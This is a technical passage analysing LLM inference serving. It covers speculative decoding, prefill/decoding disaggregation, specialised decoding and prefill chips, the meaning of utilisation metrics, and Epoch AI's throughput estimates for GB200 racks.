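Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic for the same request. *Resource-Efficient Speculative Decoding for Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) describes a round in which a cheap draft model proposes $q$ tokens and the main model checks them:

1. The draft model writes $q$ tokens one after another.
2. The main model processes all of them in one pass, reading its weights and each request's cache once. This gives its own probabilities for every drafted position and for the position after the last draft.
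3. The software goes through the drafts in order. If the main model gives a token probability $p$ and the draft model gave it $p_D$, the software accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p/p_D)$.
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it, and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, p - p_D)$. If it accepts every draft, the main model's pass supplies one extra token.

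With this rule the output has the same probabilities as ordinary decoding. A poor draft model wastes time but doesn't make the text worse.

In the simplest model of acceptance, each draft passes with the same probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. The expected number of tokens per round, including the replacement or extra token, is then

$$E = 1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^q = \frac{1-\alpha^{q+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

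With four drafts and an acceptance probability of 80%, $E$ is 3.36. Doubling the drafts to eight raises it only to 4.33, because each later draft counts only if all the earlier ones pass. The time per token is the total time for drafting, checking and correcting, divided by $E$.

In the example with eight users, a checking pass still takes 17.7 milliseconds, because the arithmetic for five tokens per user takes only 2.4 milliseconds. If drafting takes another 2 milliseconds, each user gets 3.36 tokens every 19.7 milliseconds, or about 170 per second instead of 56.

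Checking $m$ tokens per request multiplies the arithmetic by about $m$ and leaves the memory traffic almost unchanged. The whole pass therefore reaches the ridge point when $m$ equals the ridge point divided by the intensity of an ordinary step. For Llama-3-70B on H100s, that gives these limits:

| Batch size | 1,000 tokens of context | 10,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
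| 32 | 10 | 14 | 29 |
| 256 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 26 |

A large batch leaves no spare compute for even one draft token at short contexts, but at long contexts there is some at any batch size, at least for this model. With MLA, three tokens per pass can already make attention compute-bound. The slowdown starts somewhat earlier than the table suggests, because the weight layers alone become compute-bound at about 295 tokens in total.

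Measurements at short contexts are consistent with this. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026) compared the energy use of two drafting methods on an H100 and an H200, with prompts of about 260 and 1,024 tokens. In every case, drafting went from saving energy to wasting it at a batch size within a factor of two of the one at which the step reached the chip's ridge point. The H200 has more bandwidth for the same arithmetic throughput, so it reached its ridge point at a smaller batch size. A draft length that suits one chip can therefore waste energy on another.

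*Goose* (2026) shows that speculation and batching compete on two older GPUs. Speculative decoding of Llama-3-8B stopped gaining throughput at a batch size of 16 on an A40 and at 4 to 8 on an RTX 3090, while ordinary decoding kept scaling and eventually overtook it. The prototype kept finished requests in the batch as padding, so in a production system speculative decoding would probably keep gaining throughput up to slightly larger batch sizes.

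*Speculative Decoding* (2026) also finds that the relative speedup falls as batches grow, especially for a 70-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. It attributes this to the GPUs being compute-bound even at small and medium batch sizes. That explanation is doubtful because four GPUs have four times the bandwidth as well as four times the arithmetic throughput, so their ridge point is the same as one GPU's.

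Speculation can also slow decoding because of how the software is written. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on consumer hardware with llama.cpp's Metal backend. Checking five tokens took 165 milliseconds, almost four times as long as an ordinary step, because the software reread the weights for each token. Speculation with four draft tokens halved the throughput. At 9 to 13 tokens, the software switched to a different routine, and the time to check them fell to about 141 milliseconds.

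For mixture-of-experts models, small batches are a problem too, because different drafted tokens may need different experts. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, estimate that DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits reads 18.5 gigabytes of weights for one token, about 8 of which are shared by every token. If the experts for five tokens were independent, one pass would read about 57 gigabytes, or 3.1 times as much. That would cancel almost all the gain from an expected 3.36 tokens per pass. Neighbouring tokens may have more experts in common than this assumes, and in a large batch the chips read nearly all the experts with or without drafts.

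### Drafting with part of the cache

A separate draft model needs its own cache of the text, which adds overhead when the context is long. The main model can instead write the drafts itself while reading only a small selection of its cache, then check them against the full cache. *MagicDec* (2024) introduced a critical sequence length, beyond which the speedup from speculative decoding grows with batch size. With compressed caches for drafting, it made Llama-3.1-8B up to 2.51 times as fast on eight H100s.

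This method saves cache reads but reads all the weights for every drafted token. Suppose Llama-3-70B drafts four tokens using a sixteenth of its cache, with 128,000 tokens of context and the same 80% acceptance rate. For a single user, memory reads per output token rise from 182 to 224 gigabytes, so decoding slows down. With 8 users, decoding is 1.4 times as fast as it would be without drafting, and with 32 users it is 2.1 times as fast, if the system has enough memory to serve them.

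*Vegas* (2026) reports the same pattern. Its version of the method began to help Qwen3-8B at a batch size of 8 on AIME25, a set of math problems with short questions and long solutions. On LongBench-v2, which has long documents as input, it helped even with a single user.

*Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) tested ordinary drafting at several batch sizes and sequence lengths. The speedup grew with batch size for Llama 3.1 8B but shrank for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion weights. These results only partly confirm the prediction that long contexts keep large batches memory-bound.

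Few tests yet cover the context lengths that coding agents use. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) compares speculation methods across batch sizes and input lengths, but its longest inputs have 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of the median context in the coding-agent traces.

### Disaggregation

Disaggregation runs prefill and decoding on different machines. A prefill machine processes the prompt and sends the resulting cache over the network to a decoding machine, which adds the request to its batch. Requests that are already decoding no longer share a chip with the prefill of other users' prompts.

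For Llama-3-70B, the cache of a 128,000-token prompt is 41.9 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit network link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so it can transfer the cache in 0.84 seconds. This delay is small compared with the prefill, which takes about 7 seconds on eight H100s, and a prefill machine can hide most of it by sending each layer's keys and values as soon as they are ready.

When most of the context is already in storage, sending the cache to the decoding machine can take longer than the prefill. Adding 875 tokens to 119,000 stored ones takes the eight chips about 0.07 seconds, but the decoding machine needs the whole 39-gigabyte cache, which takes 0.8 seconds to send over one link and 0.1 seconds over eight. It can be faster to leave the cache on the decoding machine and run the small prefill there.

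The right ratio of machines follows from the time each request needs on both sides. If a request takes $t_p$ seconds on a prefill machine and produces $o$ tokens, and a decoding machine produces $R$ tokens per second across all its users, then

$$\frac{\text{prefill machines}}{\text{decoding machines}} = \frac{t_p R}{o}$$

A decoding machine with eight H100s and eight long requests produces about 450 tokens per second at full bandwidth. Requests with 128,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens require three prefill machines for every decoding machine, while the median coding-agent call requires about seven decoding machines for every prefill machine. The ratio changes by a factor of about 20 depending on the share of the context that is already stored, so a fixed split leaves either prefill or decoding machines idle whenever the traffic changes.

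Published ratios of decoding to prefill hardware also vary. Davies and colleagues report that DeepSeek provisions ten times as many nodes for decoding as for prefill. That figure seems to compare the smallest unit of each kind, 320 GPUs for decoding and 32 for prefill, and an operator can run several prefill units for each decoding unit. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reports a recommended ratio of one to one for a planned Nvidia prefill chip.

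The best-known measured result comes from a cluster of 96 H100s that ran DeepSeek's model with prefill and decoding on separate GPUs. Yuan and Long report 2,787 tokens per second per GPU, compared with about 78 on a single eight-GPU machine. Separating the two phases probably explains only a small part of this difference. The cluster also spread the experts over many more GPUs and served far larger batches, and Yuan and Long attribute the gain to these changes.

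The cost of $0.26 per million tokens comes from multiplying the rate of 2,787 tokens by all 96 GPUs. Some of those GPUs must have been doing prefill, so if the rate describes only the decoding GPUs, the true cost was higher.

How much prefill slows decoding on a shared chip is a better guide to the benefit of disaggregation. In the H100 test described earlier, a full prefill made decoding take about 50% longer, while a single addition to a stored context hardly slowed it. Disaggregation therefore helps services that receive new, long prompts much more than it helps agents that keep extending the same prompt. Its drawbacks include overloaded storage connections on prefill servers, which *DualPath* found.

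### Prefill chips and the status of Rubin CPX

When prefill runs on separate machines from decoding, those machines can use chips with slower memory. A 128,000-token prefill in 2,000-token chunks performs about 3,800 operations per byte, 13 times the H100's ridge point. A chip with the H100's arithmetic throughput and a tenth of its bandwidth would still be compute-bound on this work. It would be a poor choice for prefilling very short additions to a long context, which is memory-bound even on an H100.

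Nvidia announced such a chip, the Rubin CPX, in September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) describes the original design, which was to perform up to 30,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The design used GDDR7 instead of HBM. GDDR7 is slower but needs much less power.

In March 2026 the chip was missing from Nvidia's roadmap. Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for data-centre computing, confirmed in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026) that the company had "pulled CPX" to concentrate on decoding hardware that year. He still called it a good idea and expected it to return in the next generation.

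Kuo has since reported that Nvidia restarted the project and plans to begin production in the first quarter of 2027. According to 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, the new version has 168 gigabytes of HBM4 and nearly as much arithmetic capacity as a standard Rubin GPU. It would sit in its own racks and send caches to the Rubin GPUs over Ethernet.

These plans come from an analyst, not an Nvidia announcement. If they are right, the original idea of using cheap memory has mostly been dropped. The new chip would instead save money by having slower connections to other chips and less HBM than the standard GPU, which has 288 gigabytes.

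### Decoding chips with more bandwidth

Adiletta and colleagues propose the Reasoning Processing Unit (RPU) for decoding, which spreads its arithmetic over many small chips to make room for more memory connections. They were motivated by measurements on four H100s running Llama-3-70B with 16,000 input tokens and a batch size of 32, in which prefill used 90% of the chips' rated power and decoding used only 34%.

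The RPU has a ridge point of 32 operations per byte. Its memory is a modified HBM that keeps the bandwidth but has much less capacity. In one version, reading the entire memory takes 2.9 milliseconds, compared with 24 on an H100. This memory costs 1.8 times as much per gigabyte but, by the RPU designers' estimate, provides five times as much bandwidth per dollar.

All of the RPU's results are simulated. For a single user of Llama-3.1-405B, an RPU has up to 45 times lower latency than four H100s with the same power limit. Its peak bandwidth is about 12 times that of the H100s. The remaining factor of almost four comes mostly from using that bandwidth more fully, since the H100s reached only 32% of theirs in the test. A real RPU might not use its bandwidth as fully as the simulated one. With larger batches of smaller Llama models, the advantage shrinks to 15–20 times.

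The RPU is also limited by its memory, which is the smallest capacity that holds the model and the expected caches, so an operator who later wants longer contexts or more users may run out of space. It also has less spare arithmetic for speculative decoding. With 4-bit weights, checking eight tokens for a single user already takes the RPU's weight layers to the ridge point. Adiletta and colleagues assume that 4.6 of 8 drafted tokens pass on average but get a speedup of only 1.8, partly because eight passes of the 8-billion-weight draft model read almost as many weights as one pass of the 70-billion-weight main model.

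### Keeping the weights on the chip

SRAM, the memory on the processor itself, is much faster than HBM but takes up far more space per byte. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) lists 150 terabytes per second of bandwidth but only 512 megabytes of memory for the Groq 3 LPU, a chip that came out of Nvidia's licensing deal with the startup Groq. A rack of 256 chips holds 128 gigabytes, so the weights of Kimi K2.6, at 4 bits per weight, would fill about four racks and leave no room for caches.

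Nvidia's solution splits each decoding step between two kinds of chip. As Buck described it, the LPUs hold the weights and do the arithmetic that uses them, then send the intermediate results to GPUs. The GPUs keep the KV cache in HBM and handle attention. Data must cross between the LPUs and GPUs in every layer, so the connection must be very fast.

This split speeds up weight reads but leaves the cache reads in HBM. For a single user of Llama-3-70B with 128,000 tokens of context, weights make up 77% of the memory traffic, so the benefit could be large. With 32 such users, weights make up only 9%. Nvidia says that for trillion-weight models, an LPU rack combined with a rack of Rubin GPUs produces 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack. That comparison includes a new generation of GPUs, so it doesn't show how much the LPUs contribute.

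### Yuan and Long's case for slower, cheaper memory

Yuan and Long take the opposite approach to the RPU by giving up bandwidth. They argue that a buyer with few users needs enough memory to hold a large model, but on GPUs that memory comes with much more arithmetic capacity than the buyer can use. DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 400 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it needs a machine with eight H100s, which costs about $350,000 even if only a handful of people use it.

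Yuan and Long recommend a chip with little arithmetic capacity and a large amount of ordinary DDR5 memory, such as the HTX-301 by the Taiwanese company Skymizer. A server with four HTX-301 cards costs about $28,000 and has 512 gigabytes of memory. Yuan and Long put its cost at about $12 per million output tokens, compared with $21 for the eight-GPU machine serving 16 users. They also stress that the chip needs neither HBM nor advanced manufacturing, both of which are in short supply.

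The server's speed of 20.3 tokens per second for each of two users is rated, not measured. Two Skymizer executives helped with the chip's specifications and prices. The speed is physically plausible at short contexts, since it requires only about 36% of the server's peak bandwidth.

The cost comparison is less convincing. Its GPU machine serves 16 users at 17 tokens per second each. If their tokens choose experts independently, each step reads about 140 gigabytes, which uses only 9% of the machine's bandwidth. If the machine used 30%, close to what Adiletta and colleagues measured for Llama-3-70B, it would produce over three times as many tokens, at roughly $6 per million. The HTX-301's main advantage would then be its low purchase price.

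A chip designed with little arithmetic capacity, on the assumption that decoding needs little compute, can also run short of compute at long contexts. DeepSeek-R1 uses MLA with 128 heads, so at 128,000 tokens of context, attention takes 2.2 trillion operations per token, while the whole four-card server can perform only 59 trillion per second. Two users would get at most 13 tokens per second each, even at peak arithmetic throughput. The server can't reach its rated speed above about 80,000 tokens of context.

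Yuan and Long concede that GPU clusters are better suited to large-scale serving, and they suggest that GPUs could handle prefill for the HTX-301. Long prompts would require this, because the weight arithmetic alone for 128,000 tokens would take the server almost three minutes.

### The case for general-purpose chips

MLA is also a problem for the RPU. With 64 heads and an 8-bit cache, it performs 242 operations per byte, so attention on a chip with a ridge point of 32 would take almost eight times as long as reading the cache. Adiletta and colleagues tested only Llama models, whose attention needs far less arithmetic. Even so, the model with 405 billion weights became compute-bound beyond a batch size of 8. An H100 or GB200 can do arithmetic fast enough for either kind of attention.

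The workload may also change faster than the hardware. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, favour separate chips for prefill and decoding, and cite the Rubin CPX as a sign that the industry is moving that way. Nvidia's withdrawal of the original chip shows how quickly such plans can change. Zhao and Liu also expect that new kinds of model, such as diffusion models, could overturn today's hardware requirements. They propose connecting several kinds of chip in one system, so an operator can change the mix without waiting for a new generation of chips.

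Davies and colleagues at Nvidia make the strongest quantitative argument for flexibility. In their performance model, chips that rely on SRAM alone can be very fast with small models and short contexts. At lower speeds per user, however, they are almost ten times less efficient per watt than designs with DRAM (the type of memory in HBM), and with a context of 128,000 tokens they can't serve even Llama-3-70B. Doubling or quadrupling bandwidth helps a great deal in the model, but further increases help less because delays in communication between chips take up a growing share of each step.

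Finally, AI laboratories can use GPUs for training when demand for answers is low. Patel and Singh describe GPUs as the standard hardware for training and the most flexible choice overall. Training needs a lot of arithmetic, and at Yuan and Long's prices, each trillion 16-bit operations per second costs about $44 on an H100 and about $475 on the HTX-301 server. An operator who buys decoding chips therefore has to be confident of having enough decoding to keep them busy.

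## What utilisation figures mean when decoding waits for memory

Operators and outside analysts often use a single utilisation percentage to describe how well a chip is working. For one H100 decoding long requests, that figure could be about 2%, 80% or 100%, depending on which of three similarly named measures they use.

### Three measures

Arithmetic utilisation compares the operations that the model needs with the number the chip could perform in the same time. Bandwidth utilisation does the same for bytes. If a piece of work takes $t$ seconds, then

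$$\text{arithmetic utilisation} = \frac{\text{useful operations}}{t \times \text{peak operations per second}}$$

$$\text{bandwidth utilisation} = \frac{\text{useful bytes read}}{t \times \text{memory bandwidth}}$$

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) and model bandwidth utilisation (MBU) count only the computation and memory traffic that the model requires, so software can't raise either figure by repeating a calculation or reading a cache twice.

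The "GPU utilisation" in monitoring tools such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi is the share of time in which at least one kernel, a routine that runs on the GPU, is active. A kernel that spends most of its time waiting for memory counts just as much as one that multiplies matrices at the peak rate. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Memory Gap*, profiled an H100 while it decoded with the largest batches that fit. On average, 62–77% of the chip's processor blocks were active, but the number of thread groups in progress was only 10–31% of the maximum.

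Dividing the first formula by the second gives a fixed relationship between the two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{arithmetic utilisation}}{\text{bandwidth utilisation}} = \frac{\text{arithmetic intensity}}{\text{ridge point}}$$

In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) uses this identity to explain why low arithmetic utilisation in decoding need not mean poor engineering. Liu's example is a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 on Nvidia's H20, an export version with much less arithmetic capacity than the H100. The H20's ridge point is 74 operations per byte at 8 bits. Decoding 64 requests together takes about 11 operations per byte, so software that reaches 80% of peak bandwidth has an arithmetic utilisation of 12%.

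On H100s, whose 8-bit ridge point is about 590, the same work at the same bandwidth utilisation would have an arithmetic utilisation of 1.5%. That is an eighth of the H20's figure, but decoding would be only about 16% slower, because the H100's memory is slightly slower (3.35 terabytes per second against 4.0). Most of the difference in utilisation comes from the H100's extra arithmetic capacity, which this work can't use.

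### The 4% ceiling at 128,000 tokens

At 128,000 tokens of context, Llama-3-70B needs 476 billion operations per output token, and an H100 can compute fast enough to produce about 2,080 tokens per second. But each token also requires reading 41.9 gigabytes of cache, which limits the H100 to about 80 tokens per second. Arithmetic utilisation therefore can't exceed 80/2,080, or about 4%, at any batch size.

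A real system stays below that. Eight H100s can hold 11 such requests and, once weight reads are included, produce at most 490 tokens per second, or 61 per chip. At that rate, their arithmetic utilisation is 2.9%, with the memory running at full speed.

An analyst who assumes 40% arithmetic utilisation, a typical figure for training, would estimate an output of about 830 tokens per second per H100. That is 10 times what the cache reads allow and 14 times what the eight chips could produce. An analyst who also ignores attention and counts only two operations per weight would estimate 2,830 tokens per second, which is 46 times too high.

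The error depends strongly on context length. The next table gives the limits per H100 for Llama-3-70B at 16 bits, leaving out weight reads:

| Context in tokens | Tokens/s, arithmetic alone | Tokens/s, cache reads alone | Highest arithmetic utilisation | Error of a 40% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,930 | 10,200 | 100% | none |
| 10,000 | 5,950 | 1,020 | 17% | 2.3 times too high |
| 32,000 | 4,420 | 320 | 7% | 5.5 times too high |
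| 128,000 | 2,080 | 80 | 4% | 10 times too high |

A large enough batch can reach 40% utilisation at a context of 1,000 tokens, but no batch size can beyond about 3,900 tokens. These ceilings apply to grouped-query attention with eight query heads per KV head. Multi-head latent attention with 64 heads and an 8-bit cache could reach about 39% on a GB200 during attention, so the 40% assumption would be much less wrong for such a model.

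Singh gives a ceiling of 10.2 million "tokens per second" for Llama-3-70B on an H100, which is easy to misread here. It is the memory bandwidth divided by 327,680 bytes, so it is the number of cached tokens the chip can read per second. Dividing it by the context length gives output tokens per second, as Singh explains in a later corollary. At a context of 128,000 tokens, the result is the same 80 per second.

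Singh's corresponding figure for the B200 is 24.4 million, or about 190 output tokens per second at this length, but only if the software spreads each cache across the memory of both halves of the chip. In Singh's model, a cache stored and read by only one side gets half the bandwidth.

### How much of the peak bandwidth systems reach

All these limits assume the memory runs at its peak rate. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured how close decoding comes to that rate for a single user. The study covered three models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), four Nvidia GPUs and four context lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory. For the others, Chen timed 30 decoding steps after a short warm-up and compared the median step time with the time needed to read the weights and cache once at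 peak bandwidth.

| GPU | Peak bandwidth | Bandwidth utilisation, range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 19–31% | 26% |
| A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 19–42% | 28% |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 34–72% | 52% |
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 35–81% | 69% |

Decoding used a smaller share of the available memory bandwidth on GPUs with faster memory. Chen attributes this to launch overhead. A decoding step for Qwen-2.5-7B consists of roughly 280 kernels, and the server's CPU has to start each one. Starting them takes about the same time on every GPU, so it makes up a larger part of the step when the memory is fast.

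To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of kernels once and replays it without most of the CPU's work. On the H100 with 2,048 tokens of context, the average step fell from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds across ten sessions, a 1.26-fold speedup. On the L4, the speedup was only 1.03-fold. The difference supports the idea that launch overhead matters more on faster chips.

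Launch overhead doesn't explain most of the gap, though. The H100 would take 4.58 milliseconds to read the data once, so CUDA Graphs removed 3 of about 10 excess milliseconds, and bandwidth utilisation was still only 39%. Chen's conclusion that launch overhead is the binding constraint on the H100 is stronger than this result supports.

In Chen's data, utilisation mostly falls as contexts get longer, which also points to a cause other than fixed delays. If fixed delays were the main problem, utilisation should rise, because each step has more to read. For Llama-3.1-8B on the H100, going from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens adds 1.9 gigabytes of cache, which should take 0.6 milliseconds to read, but the step became 10 milliseconds longer.

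The software may have copied the cache or read it several times per step. This is more likely than Chen's suggestion that attention arithmetic starts to matter on the L4 at these lengths. For Mistral-7B at 16,384 tokens, attention takes only about 9 billion operations, fewer than the 14.5 billion for the weights, which the L4 completes easily within a much shorter step. Chen ran the models in PyTorch, a general machine-learning library, so the results probably understate what specialised serving software achieves.

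*ForgeMegakernel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of such software, SGLang, on one H100. SGLang reached 37–79% of peak bandwidth with models of 0.6 to 13 billion weights, batches of up to 16 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. It took about 6 milliseconds per token for Qwen3-8B, half the time Chen's faster setup needed for the slightly smaller Qwen-2.5-7B.

SGLang already uses CUDA Graphs, but each kernel still takes time to start up and finish on the GPU itself. Li and colleagues put this at 4.6 microseconds per kernel for the matrix multiplications. They used AI coding agents to write programs that run the whole decoding step as a single kernel, and these reached 51–86%. Smaller models did worse because each part of the chip had less to do.

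### Large batches and long contexts

None of these tests covers the large batches that providers use. *Mind the Memory Gap* covers them for four small models, on a version of the H100 that has 64 gigabytes of memory and about half the usual bandwidth. Going from 1 to 256 requests raised the throughput of OPT-2.7B only 34-fold. Recasens and colleagues found that, at the largest batch size for each model, attention was reading memory at 93–96% of the maximum rate while its arithmetic rate stayed far below the limit. This contradicts other researchers' assumption that throughput levels off because large batches become compute-bound.

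A follow-up, *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026), repeated the analysis with Mistral-7B, in which four query heads share each KV head. The formula for long contexts predicts 4 operations per byte for its attention, and the measured values were between 3.8 and 4.0, whether the batch had 4 requests or 258. With 258 requests of about 500 tokens each, attention used 92% of the bandwidth and 0.6% of the peak arithmetic rate. Four requests of about 16,600 tokens gave nearly the same result, using 87% of the bandwidth.

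Those percentages are for attention alone. Over the whole decoding phase in the 2025 study, memory read bandwidth averaged only 48–77% of the maximum, partly because the GPU sat idle between steps while the CPU prepared the next one. With OPT-1.3B and 512 requests, this idle time reached 30% of decoding. Running several copies of the model on the same GPU filled many of the gaps and raised throughput by 34%, although larger models leave little room for extra copies.

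*No Request Left Behind* (2024) reports that its serving system, Medha, reached up to 92% bandwidth utilisation in its best configurations when decoding long contexts with Llama-3-70B on many chips. In prefill, Medha reached 50–60% arithmetic utilisation with the same model. Each figure uses the measure that can come near 100% for its phase. A typical service probably does worse than Medha's best case because its requests vary in length and arrive irregularly.

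### What counts as a useful byte

Two teams can report different bandwidth utilisation for the same speed if they count bytes differently. Li and colleagues point out that a decoding step reads only a few rows of the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. Counting the whole table can inflate utilisation by a factor of up to 1.22, and they found this mistake in two published systems. Chen's byte count includes the full weights, including the embedding table, so the percentages in that study are also slightly too high.

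The possible error is much larger for mixture-of-experts models. *MoE-CAP* (2024) proposes counting only the experts that the tokens in a batch actually use, plus the cache. For a model that chooses 8 of 256 experts per token, Liu's formula for the expected share is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{8}{256}\right)^b$$

if tokens choose their experts evenly and independently. A single request reads about 3% of the experts in each layer, while a batch of 64 reads about 87%. Counting all the weights would therefore be nearly right for the large batch and wildly wrong for the single request.

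The denominator also varies. *MegaOps* (2026) divides by the highest bandwidth a test program reached on the same GPU, which gives a higher percentage than dividing by the manufacturer's figure. In Liu's calibration of H20s, a simple copying test reached 81% of the manufacturer's figure. If that is close to the practical maximum, software at 75% has little room to improve.

Recasens and colleagues used hardware counters, which record all memory traffic, including repeated reads. Wasteful software can therefore produce a high reading.

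Even with a consistent count, bandwidth utilisation is a poor way to compare methods that read different amounts of data. Chen ran Qwen-2.5-7B on an L4 with 16-bit weights and with three programs for 4-bit weights:

| Weights and software | Time per token | Bandwidth utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, PyTorch | 62.3 ms | 82% |
| 4-bit, bitsandbytes | 59.4 ms | 22% |
| 4-bit, AutoAWQ with Marlin | 45.2 ms | 29% |
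| 4-bit, ExLlamaV2 | 17.4 ms | 75% |

The slowest version has the highest utilisation. Utilisation is still useful within the 4-bit group, where it shows that the first two programs gain little from the smaller weights.

### When memory capacity is the limit

Zhao and Liu argue that a system can run out of memory capacity, and so be unable to take another request, while its arithmetic and bandwidth utilisation are both low. They propose describing a workload by two other quantities, operational intensity (the same as arithmetic intensity) and capacity footprint (the memory needed per request, including an equal share of the weights). With 11 requests of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3-70B has a footprint of about 55 gigabytes per request, and the total of 601 gigabytes nearly fills eight H100s.

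With dense attention, however, a full memory doesn't by itself cause low bandwidth utilisation, because the memory footprint equals the number of bytes read per output token. A shortage of capacity limits the batch size instead. Eight H100s running a single 128,000-token request could in theory reach 100% bandwidth utilisation, because the measure counts reading all the weights for one user as entirely useful work. At that utilisation they would produce 147 tokens per second, compared with 490 for a batch of 11.

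Zhao and Liu's argument fits sparse attention better, because each request then occupies far more memory than a step reads for it. In the earlier example, a GB200 rack holds 2,100 requests with Kimi K2.6's weights and GLM-5.2's cache. One step reads about 1,380 gigabytes, which takes 2.4 milliseconds at peak bandwidth. If communication and other fixed delays add 5 milliseconds, bandwidth utilisation is about 32% and arithmetic utilisation about 8%, even though the memory is full.

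Liu also treats capacity as a separate resource and shows that it can determine how to divide a model among chips. For the DeepSeek model on 16 H20s with 8,000 tokens of context, splitting every request's attention heads over all the chips means each chip must store every cache, which limits the system to about 70 requests. Assigning whole requests to individual chips raises the limit to about 644. In Liu's calculation, the first layout answers a single user 2.4 times as fast, so the better choice depends on how many people use the system at once.

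### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Does prefill or training software use the chip well? | Arithmetic utilisation |
| Does decoding software read its data quickly enough? | Bandwidth utilisation, with the byte count and peak stated |
| Can the system take more requests? | Free memory, and time per step compared with the required speed |
| Does a smaller cache or a new attention design help? | Output tokens per second per chip, at equal context length, speed per user and quality |
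| Is the chip doing anything at all? | The monitoring tool's GPU utilisation |

For the second question, Liu suggests rough thresholds. Above 70% bandwidth utilisation, decoding software is close to its limit. Between 40% and 70%, better scheduling or overlap may help, and below 40% something is probably wrong with the system as a whole. Liu says these numbers come from practical experience and still need testing.

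An average over a whole service is harder to interpret because it mixes prefill and decoding. Suppose eight H100s run Llama-3-70B for coding agents, and each call adds 875 tokens to a cached context of 119,000 and generates 214. If prefill reaches 70% of the peak arithmetic rate and decoding uses the full memory bandwidth with 12 requests at a time, overall arithmetic utilisation is about 13%, and decoding takes 85% of the time. Without prefix caching, prefill would take most of the time and arithmetic utilisation would rise to over 60%, but the chips would complete far fewer calls per hour.

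## Estimating throughput for long-context workloads

An operator can measure utilisation on a running system, but an outsider has to calculate how much text a large number of chips could produce from the model, the hardware and the length of the requests. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI did this for all 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These racks made up about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity.

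In this calculation, every rack runs Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, and every request produces 1,000 output tokens. The input is 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens long. An input of 8,000 tokens is slightly above the average on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, and 25,000 is typical of coding agents. Epoch AI had only anecdotal evidence that coding sessions reach 128,000. Each user should get at least 35 tokens per second, roughly what Moonshot and OpenAI delivered at the time.

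### Arithmetic and memory time

For $b$ requests with 8,000 input tokens each, a GB200 rack running at its peak rates needs these times, in milliseconds:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Memory traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | $1b$ | $0.9 + 0.0005b$ |
| Decoding, 1,000 steps | $0.3b$ | $868 + 0.5b$ |

The 868 milliseconds is the time needed to read the 500 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times, and $0.5b$ is the time needed to read the caches. The arithmetic has two parts because the chips multiply weights at their 4-bit rate but compute attention at their 8-bit rate, which is half as fast.

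Epoch AI gives the decoding arithmetic as $0.3b$ when describing the stage but uses $0.5b$ when combining the stages. Kimi K2.6's dimensions give $0.29b$, so $0.3b$ is right.

The next step is to combine the stages. With chunked prefill, the rack can work on new prompts while decoding waits for memory. If the overlap were perfect, a full cycle of prefill and 1,000 decoding steps would take as long as the larger of the two totals. With the $0.5b$ from the article, that is

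$$t = \max(1.5b,\ 869 + 0.5b)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

and the rack produces $1{,}000b$ tokens in that time. With 100 requests, memory traffic takes 919 milliseconds and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. Throughput keeps rising until there are 869 requests and then levels off at 667,000, because arithmetic has become the limit. With $0.3b$, throughput would level off at about 1,090 requests and 769,000 tokens per second.

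With longer prompts, arithmetic becomes the limit at far fewer requests, because the attention computation in prefill grows with the square of the prompt length. Epoch AI estimates that at 25,000 input tokens, this happens at 130 requests instead of 869.

Overlap is less complete in practice because attention runs separately for each request. Epoch AI accounts for the incomplete overlap in the final figures, and it matters most for long contexts.

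Epoch AI assumes that speculative decoding triples decoding throughput at a given batch size, as the best current versions do. It doesn't speed up prefill, so total throughput rises only 1.6 to 2 times. With 8,000 input tokens, theoretical throughput is around 610,000 tokens per second per GB200 rack (640,000 in a later passage), or 36 billion across all the racks.

### Fitting the model to benchmark runs

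Real systems are slower than this. To find out by how much, Epoch AI used InferenceX, a public benchmark by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that runs open models on many kinds of hardware. It took 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic architecture as K2.6, and added three unknowns to the model:

- the share of peak arithmetic that the chips reach
- the share of peak bandwidth that they reach
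- a fixed delay per decoding step

The fixed delay matters most when the batch is small, while arithmetic efficiency matters only when arithmetic is the limit, so runs with different batch sizes can separate these effects. Epoch AI chose the values that gave the smallest median error in the wait for the first token and in the time per token after that. The best fit was 65% of peak arithmetic, 30% of peak bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. These values lower the estimate for a GB200 rack with 8,000 input tokens to 400,000 tokens per second.

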